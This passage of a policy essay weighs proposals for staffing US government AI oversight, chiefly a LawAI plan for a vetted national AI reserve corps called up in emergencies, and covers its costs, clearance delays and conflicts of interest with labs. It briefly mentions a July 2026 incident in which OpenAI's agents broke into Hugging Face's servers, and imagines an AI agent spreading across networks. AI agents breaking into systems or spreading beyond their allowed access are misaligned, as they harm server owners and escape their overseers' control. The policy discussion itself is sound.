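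The same arithmetic applies when companies nominate staff for the Tech Force. A lab that draws up a shortlist of 20 engineers influences the result even if the agency makes the final choice. An oversight body that used both kinds of scheme might get worried fellows from donors and contented engineers from labs. Its staff would then hold a wider range of opinions than either source would provide alone, but their average opinion would depend on which source had sent more people.

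### Reserve experts for a crisis

LawAI proposes a still shorter form of service, a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet technical experts from companies, universities and nonprofits in advance, give them security clearances, and call them up in national emergencies involving AI, such as a stolen model helping attackers or an AI agent spreading across computer networks. Reservists would train together regularly and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

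One argument for a reserve is that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at near-industry salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and their knowledge would quickly become outdated if they were away from the newest models. Another is that a reserve could bring people in sooner. LawAI found that even the faster routes into federal service routinely take three to six months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Vetting people beforehand means the delay comes when it does less harm.

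A few weeks of service barely affects a person's pay or career. A reserve could therefore recruit people who would not take a permanent government job at any salary, including those who think their most useful work is at a lab. Of all the schemes, a reserve has the widest pool of potential recruits, and willingness to join it is the weakest evidence of a person's motives.

A reserve of lab employees and other experts, called up in a crisis, has the sharpest conflict of interest. In the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the people who knew most about the agents worked for OpenAI. If a reserve of 100 had 12 members from each of five labs and one lab's model caused a crisis, the government could send home that lab's 12 and still have 88 people, but it would lose those who know the model best. Members from rival labs would have some interest in making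 the failure look bad. A sensible rule would have the lab's own staff supply facts and help with repairs, while reservists from outside the labs checked their account and advised on what to do.

LawAI acknowledges that share ownership is a major barrier. Having to sell shares for a few weeks' service is unattractive, and limits on later work could outlast the service by years. Companies may also refuse to release staff in a crisis, when the companies need them most. Job protection would stop a lab from punishing a reservist for serving, but her manager might still be unhappy about it. Many AI specialists in the United States aren't citizens, which bars them from most clearances however early the vetting starts.

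The proposed reserve looks sound as a supplement to permanent staff but would be risky as a replacement for them. LawAI's proposal covers responding to emergencies and leaves preventing them to further research. A reserve can't test each new model before release, and somebody in government has to recognise that a crisis has begun and know which experts to call. LawAI also warns that hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates. The reserve would therefore depend on permanent staff competent enough to choose its members and to judge their advice when they disagreed.
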